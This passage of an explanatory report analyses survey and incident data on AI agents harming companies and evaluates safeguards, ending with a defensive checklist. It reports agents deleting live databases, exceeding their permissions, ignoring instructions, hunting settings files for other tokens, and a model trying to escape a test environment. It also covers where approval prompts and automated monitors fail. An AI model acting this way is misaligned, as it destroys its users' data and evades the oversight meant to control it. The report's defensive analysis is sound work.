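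The security company Trellix studied insider incidents, which come from people or programs that already have access to a company's systems. Trellix hired an independent agency to survey 600 heads of security in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* ("New study"). Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 95 per cent of the companies had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system in the past year. Respondents at the 587 companies with any insider incident attributed an average of 28 per cent of incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43 per cent to careless people and 29 per cent to deliberate abuse.

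The 28 per cent is an average of each company's own percentage, so it may differ from agents' share of all incidents. If one company had a single incident, caused by an agent, and another had 99, all caused by people, the average would be 50 per cent although agents caused only one incident in 100. The national figures range from 20 per cent in Saudi Arabia to 29 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, the latter reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026). With 40 respondents in each country, that difference may be due to chance.

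The 95 per cent figure is weaker still because, as Help Net Security notes, it includes any linked incident, however minor. Only 78 per cent of respondents count AI agents as part of insider risk, so at least 17 per cent reported a link to an agent or other autonomous system without counting agents as part of that risk. In some of these incidents, the "insider" may therefore have been an employee using an AI tool.

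None of these surveys gives a number of events per company, but an older kind of insider survey does. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026) reports research by the Ponemon Institute in which careless or mistaken insiders caused 13.8 incidents per organisation a year, at an average cost of $747,107 each. A company could use similar figures for agents to plan a budget. But all 354 organisations Ponemon studied had already had at least one material insider incident. Including companies with none would lower the average by an amount that depends on how many there are.

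Every sponsor of the agent surveys sells protection against the problem its survey asked about. Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey and Zenity for the earlier one, and each helped write its questionnaire, though the alliance did the analysis. EMA did its survey for Cequence Security, and Trellix paid for its own. Respondents may still have answered honestly, but a sponsor can influence how broad the questions are and which result gets attention. In Zenity's survey, 53 per cent said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8 per cent said they never do. Zenity's chief executive called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who did not answer "never", including any who were unsure.

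### Reviews of public incident records

StackGen, which sells a platform for running IT systems, reviewed a wider set of records than Cyera did. According to Channel Dive, it covered almost 180,000 public records and attributed one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents to AI. In at least nine documented cases since 2025, agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems.

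If every record were a separate incident, about 18,000 would involve AI, and nine cases of destruction by agents would be one in 2,000 of those. That ratio suggests that such destruction is a very small part of what StackGen calls AI incidents. It doesn't measure how often agents destroy things, because it is a share of reported incidents, not of all the agents in use. The category may also be very broad, since StackGen's data covers AI providers along with cloud, payment and communications companies, and an ordinary outage at a chatbot company could count as an AI incident.

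Adversa AI, another security vendor, also counted nine cases. Its list covers publicly documented cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data, on personal drives as well as company systems. The two lists may include the same well-known events, so the matching totals don't confirm each other.

Cyera counted 65 deletions, about seven times as many as Adversa AI. The dates are unlikely to explain the difference, because Cyera places its sharp rise in December 2025 and the months after, which Adversa AI also covers. Adversa AI's stricter standard of documentation probably explains more of it, since Cyera accepts individual complaints on GitHub. The number of deletions is therefore very uncertain, and calculating a rate would also require a denominator.

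The table puts the figures side by side.

| Source | What it counts | Out of what | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | Public cases of direct harm in live systems | No denominator | 188 | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Actions that appeared irreversible | 998,481 sampled actions | 0.8% | Unknown, most may be harmless |
| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Token Security | Organisations with an agent-related incident in a year | 418 respondents | 65% | Some business impact, by their own account |
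| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Zenity | Organisations with a security incident involving an agent in a year | 445 respondents | 47% | Not graded |
| EMA, in TechInformed | Organisations where an agent went out of scope | 202 respondents | 65% | 29% measurable impact, 36% near miss |
| Trellix, in Help Net Security | Average share of insider incidents attributed to AI or autonomous systems | 587 companies with insider incidents | 28% | Not graded |
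| StackGen, in Channel Dive | Cases of agents destroying data or live systems | Almost 180,000 public records | At least 9 | Severe |
| Adversa AI | Cases of coding agents destroying data | No denominator | 9 | Severe |

Averaging the percentages would be meaningless, because only the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys measure nearly the same thing. A company also cannot combine the rows to estimate its yearly chance of losing a live database. The rows limited to severe harm have no useful denominator, and nobody knows what fraction of the surveyed incidents were that serious.

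### Data that would give a real rate

Insurers could come close to measuring how common the harm is. An insurer already knows how many companies it covers, for how long, and how much money each claim involves. If it also recorded which customers use agents, and which losses an agent caused without an attacker, it could publish the number of claims per thousand insured companies a year and the size of the losses. These figures would leave out losses the policy excludes and small losses that customers bear themselves, such as a deletion that engineers repaired in an afternoon. They would suit a finance director who wants to know how often agents cost a company serious money.

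Cloud hosts could count those repairs. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours and, according to its statement quoted by ITPro, offers an instant undo through its API. When a customer undoes a deletion, there is a good chance nobody wanted it. Railway could divide the number of undone deletions by the total number of deletions or by the number of databases it hosts. It would be hard to tell which deletions came from agents, because an agent and an ordinary script can send the same command with the same token. Giving agents separate tokens would solve most of that problem. The count would still include deletions that people undid because they changed their minds, and would miss mistakes nobody noticed within 48 hours.

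AI developers have the most data on both harmful and harmless use. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that these happened in internal testing as well as real use, and that most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

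That total seems enormous next to 188, but it also has to be compared with the number of tests run. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces many incidents. For example, in tests where Claude Opus 5.5 could finish the task only by escaping a closed test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, and no company would lose anything.

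To calculate a rate that companies could use, developers would have to separate tests from customers' work and publish the number of sessions. They would also have to contact a random sample of customers whose agents had run destructive commands, because logs rarely show what a customer lost. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session, or tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through.

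The most direct method would be to spend a year following a random sample of companies that use agents, applying the same definition of serious harm to each. If the true rate were one company in 100, a sample of 1,000 would produce about ten cases, and the researchers could put the rate at roughly 5 to 18 per 1,000. That would be precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in ten or one in 10,000.

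## Choosing safeguards and testing what they would have stopped

A company doesn't need a reliable rate before it protects itself, because some safeguards cost little. Halamish and Tokarev recommend five controls, in this order:

1. Require approval before irreversible actions, such as deletions and transfers.
2. Give an agent no more authority than the person it works for.
3. Check each action at the moment the agent takes it.
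4. Set hard limits on spending and on the rate of requests.
5. Log every action.

They say the first control would cover most of the 65 deletions. They also say that all five controls together would have prevented most of the 344 company cases, but that approval alone would not have, contrary to what RIAMO reported in October.

Cyera gives no case-by-case test for either claim. For the larger claim to hold, the controls would have had to stop most of the 344 cases, which means at least 173. If each case has only one class, Cyera has published a class for 218 cases. Of those, 23 are hidden corruption, which these controls are least likely to prevent. The controls would then have had to stop 173 of the other 195, or a good number of the 126 cases whose class is unknown.

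### Approval for irreversible actions

Requiring approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money. It does little to prevent invented test results or a leak that starts with printing an ordinary-looking file, because few companies would require approval for those steps.

Requiring approval can delay work. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a script runs Claude Code in manual mode, the program denies any action that needs approval unless the company has allowed it in advance. A company that runs agents overnight must therefore decide beforehand what they may do, or the work may be unfinished in the morning.

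Approval requests also take attention, and people tend to stop reading them after approving many harmless ones, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a careful reader would also approve nearly every harmless request. Many users, especially experienced ones, avoid the requests by letting the agent run without approvals.

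Anthropic tested people's attention by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and people caught only six that it missed.

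The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify making its automated check the default. But the artificial setting does not easily explain why refusals fell during a session, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

People outside the software industry also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. One group of 34 had to decide on every action and approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. If companies' staff behaved the same way, they would approve about a third of unwanted deletions.

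A second group of 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions referred to them. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that never wants an agent to delete production data should choose "never".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

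Better approval requests would help with the second problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show only a command on a single line. At PocketOS, that line would have identified the disk only by a string of letters and digits, and a busy developer might well have approved the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, recommends also showing whether the action can be undone.

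### The approval load, and undo as an alternative

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 0.8 per cent of them are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. If each irreversible action needed approval, the company would have 80 approvals a day, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each.

The table compares this with two other approaches. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the company can make 60 of the 80 actions reversible.

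| Approach | Approvals a day | Reviewing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10,000 | Almost 14 hours at 5 seconds each | Reviewers stop reading |
| Approve by risk | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes at 2 minutes each | Nobody sees a dangerous action that the company has classed as safe |
| Make actions undoable, approve the rest | 20 | 40 minutes at 2 minutes each | Somebody has to notice the damage in time |

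Requiring approval for every action may be the least safe choice, though it looks the most cautious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer can read five requests carefully but is likely to approve a harmful one after approving 300 harmless ones. Even 80 requests a day may be too many for one person, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Anthropic reports that sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can act without asking, reduced Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent. In the example, a cut of that size would still leave 1,600 of the 10,000 requests.

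Approving by risk requires deciding what is risky, and people often disagree. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was only 0.52 on a version of kappa. A company should therefore write down which actions need approval on which systems, rather than leave the choice to each developer. The list should include every deletion in production, because an agent or a labelling program may wrongly assume that a backup exists.

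Cyera's five controls don't include undo or backups, which would reduce the harm from many deletions. Among the reports of file misuse with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair. Undo could have made many of the cases in the first two groups easy to repair.

Soft deletes are one form of undo, and versioning and staging are others. Versioning keeps earlier copies of a file, so it also helps when an agent overwrites something. Staging holds changes back until a person accepts them as a batch. The researchers who ran the file study built YoloFS, which stages changes to files. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the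 user less.

YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it would not have protected PocketOS's remote database. Undo also can't reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again. It uses storage, and it can fail if nobody notices the damage before the waiting period ends. Corruption may go unnoticed for months, so a company also needs some older backups.

Actions that nobody can undo should still require human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

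### Authority no greater than the user's

Under Cyera's second control, an agent working for a clerk can read and change only what the clerk can. This prevents a common problem in which employees share an agent that has one powerful account, and any of them can reach the payroll by asking it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* reports that 43 per cent of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents. Replacing these accounts takes work, because every system the agent uses must be able to identify the person the agent is acting for.

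The control fails when that person already has too much access. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, the workers left 96 per cent of their permissions unused.

The 96 per cent includes the permissions of people who never opened the application. Workers who did anything in an application left 83 per cent of their permissions unused. The second figure is the better estimate for an agent that takes over an active employee's account, so about five in six of its permissions are ones the employee doesn't normally use.

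Oso's study reports that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications. If that were true of every application, and those workers used 17 per cent of their permissions, overall use would be about 0.7 per cent, not the reported 4 per cent. A few heavily used applications could explain the difference. Oso also found that 31 per cent of workers could change or delete sensitive data. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) applies that figure to regulated data, such as health records, which can't be right because only 13 per cent of workers could reach regulated data.

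The companies in the sample already pay for tools that manage access or data. In Oso and Cyera's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Oso's chief executive argues that the average company is almost certainly worse. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and Oso and Cyera both sell products that address the problem. A permission that goes unused for 90 days may still be necessary. An accountant may close the books once a year, and an engineer may go years without restoring a backup.

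Those exceptions may justify leaving the permission with the person, but they rarely justify giving it to an agent. For example, the small hotel's developer may need to be able to delete bookings, but the agent that fixes the date check only needs to edit the code and run the tests in staging. In March, Cyera advised companies to give each agent its own identity, limited to its task and not inherited from a human account. The second control in the May report is weaker, because an agent with all of its user's permissions would satisfy it.

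With narrow permissions, someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent will stop whenever that person has forgotten something. Oso recommends starting agents with read-only access and using their logs to decide which permissions to add.

### Controls at the moment of execution

An alert usually arrives after the action. In Trellix's survey, companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, Help Net Security reports. By comparison, the agent at PocketOS acted in nine seconds. The third control therefore puts a check between the agent and the system to block harmful actions before they happen. It can address deletions, leaks and unauthorised changes, provided the check detects them.

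The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as refusing every request to delete a production database. This is predictable, but it also blocks legitimate deletions. Anthropic's auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, uses a language model for harder decisions. Auto mode allows file reading and edits within the project without a check. The model compares most other actions with the user's request and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond it.

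Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. At 10,000 actions a day, that would be about 40 unnecessary blocks, though the agent can often find another safe way to do the task. The early version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

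Yan found a similar error rate in a program that uses a language model to sort agents' tools by what they do. For "never" rules, the program missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Such a check would catch many mistakes, but it shouldn't be a company's only protection for a live database.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

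Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. This fits the evidence on fatigue, since a person who sees a few important requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees hundreds of routine ones.

### Cost and rate ceilings

A cost ceiling stops an agent when it has spent a set amount, and a rate ceiling limits how many requests it can make in a given time. Both mainly address runaway bills. Halamish and Tokarev claim that these ceilings turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one".

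It is sometimes possible to calculate what a safeguard would have stopped. In the story of the agent that made 2.3 million paid calls, each call cost about two cents. A $200 spending limit would have stopped it after about 9,700 calls, or about ten minutes at 16 calls a second. But someone would have had to choose $200 in advance, and a limit that low would also stop legitimate work that costs more.

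The spending limit also has to cover the services that charge for the agent's activity. A limit on model spending would have caught the 11-day LangChain loop, but it could have missed most of the bill for the 2.3 million calls, because those charges came from an outside data provider. The limit must also stop the agent rather than only send a warning, because an email sent on Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

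Ceilings help less with other kinds of harm. A limit on losses could have ended the GPT-5 trading contest earlier, but it wouldn't have made the trades better. A rate limit can slow an agent that deletes thousands of files one by one, but not one that deletes a whole database with a single request.

### A log of every action

The fifth control is a record of what the agent did, when, for whom, and on which systems and data. The record helps a company find out what happened, repair the damage and correct the permissions that allowed it, but it can't stop an action.

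Halamish and Tokarev write that data corruption stays hidden mainly because companies lack such logs. That is probably too strong. A log can show that an agent added 4,000 customer records at 3 a.m., but not that the customers don't exist. To find that out, somebody has to compare the records with another source, such as payments. The log then shows which other records came from the same session and need checking.

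A log is much less useful if the agent shares an account with people. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 31 per cent of organisations let agents operate under human users' identities. If one of those agents deletes a file, the log may record the deletion as an employee's. Each entry should therefore identify both the agent and the person it was working for.

Logs take up storage, and they also need protection because they can contain passwords or customer data. A company should keep them where the agent has no permission to change or delete them. In separate advice from July, ASD (2026) recommends live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent, which would make a log useful while the agent is still working.

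### Why instructions are weaker than permissions

The hotel's developer could tell the agent to work only in staging. The agent's model would receive that instruction along with the task, the code and any error messages, and would usually follow it. The developer could instead make sure the agent has no access token for production. The booking system would then reject the agent's command even if the model had misunderstood the instruction.

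Agents' failure to follow instructions contributed to 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 of the 56, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. In 28, the program had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long conversation to make room. Some reports involved both problems. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the program had dropped.

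Replit's agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Replit then separated development and production databases, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

Permissions can stop an agent from deleting bookings altogether, but they can't easily limit it to deleting only the duplicates. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several practitioners described agents that stayed within the workspace they had permission to use but still did more than the task required. Instructions can cover these finer distinctions and take little effort to write. They can also work well. In OpenAI's tests, a written policy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions. A company should still assume that an agent may at some point use any permission it has.

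### Testing the controls on PocketOS

PocketOS's deletion is well enough documented to test each control. The table adds three safeguards that are not on Cyera's list.

| Safeguard | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Approval before deletion | Could have stopped it, if the request had named the live database and the person had read it |
| Authority no greater than the user's | None, because the token carried the user's own authority |
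| Check at the moment of execution | Could have stopped it, though such checks miss some cases |
| Cost and rate ceilings | None, because one cheap request was enough |
| Log of every action | No prevention, but a clearer account of what happened |
| Token limited to the task | Would have stopped it, because managing domains does not require deleting disks |
| Soft delete | Would have made the deletion reversible for 48 hours |
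| Separate, recent backup | Would have greatly reduced the gap in the data |

Only two of Cyera's five controls could have prevented the deletion, and neither was certain to. The third control would have had a good chance of stopping it because Anthropic designed its check to block a very similar sequence of actions. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens.

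The second control would not have stopped the deletion, because Crane could delete the database himself and so the agent never exceeded his authority. Railway would have refused the deletion if the token could only manage domains. But Abdelwahab lists no such token, so PocketOS might have had to keep the broader token where the agent could not read it.

A soft delete would not have prevented the outage, because the database would still have gone offline. But Crane noticed the loss well within 48 hours, so he could have reversed the deletion without waiting for Railway to find a copy. A recent backup with another provider would have helped even if Railway had lost everything. That backup would have needed separate credentials, or an agent that found the wrong token could have deleted it too.

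A simple approval step would not have helped at DataTalks.Club, however, because Grigorev agreed to the deletion. At AWS, a role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and the peer review Amazon introduced afterwards would have given a second engineer the chance to refuse it.

In two of these three cases, a person or role had enough authority to approve or carry out the deletion, and in the third the agent found a token with that authority. If many of Cyera's 65 deletions are similar, limiting agents to their tasks and making deletions reversible would do more to prevent lasting damage than the second control as Cyera words it. Cyera could check this by filling in the same table for all 65.

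### A checklist in order

The first steps work even when nobody is paying attention, so they come before the steps that rely on reviewers.

1. **Find the access that agents already have.** Search code folders, settings files and old scripts for passwords and access tokens. Remove any that the agents' tasks don't require, starting with those that can delete or change live data.
2. **Give each agent its own account.** Start with read-only access and low-risk tasks, then add permissions one at a time. To test the limits, use the agent's account to try to delete an empty test database in production. The system should refuse.
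3. **Make deletions and changes reversible.** Turn on soft delete for databases, disks and cloud storage, and versioning for files. Check that both also apply to requests from other programs, not only to clicks on a website.
4. **Keep a separate backup.** Store it with another provider, under credentials that no agent can read. Restore it to a test system every few months and note how much recent data is missing and how long recovery takes.
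5. **Set spending and rate limits.** Cover every service that charges for use, including outside data providers. Choose limits that stop the agent, and name a person who can raise them.
6. **Require approval for what nobody can undo.** Write down which actions need it. Each request should show the exact target, whether it is in production, and what the action will destroy or send.
7. **Count the requests.** If one person gets more than a few dozen a day, narrow the agent's permissions or make more of its actions reversible. From time to time, include a harmless test request that the reviewer ought to refuse.
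8. **Add an automatic check for other risky actions.** Measure how many harmful test actions it misses and how much legitimate work it blocks. Keep human review for important changes to production.
9. **Log each action with the agent, the person and the target.** Store the log where agents can't change it, and regularly compare a random sample of finished work with the original data.
10. **Rehearse a deletion.** Have an agent delete a copy of a real database, then time how long staff take to notice, stop the agent and restore the data.
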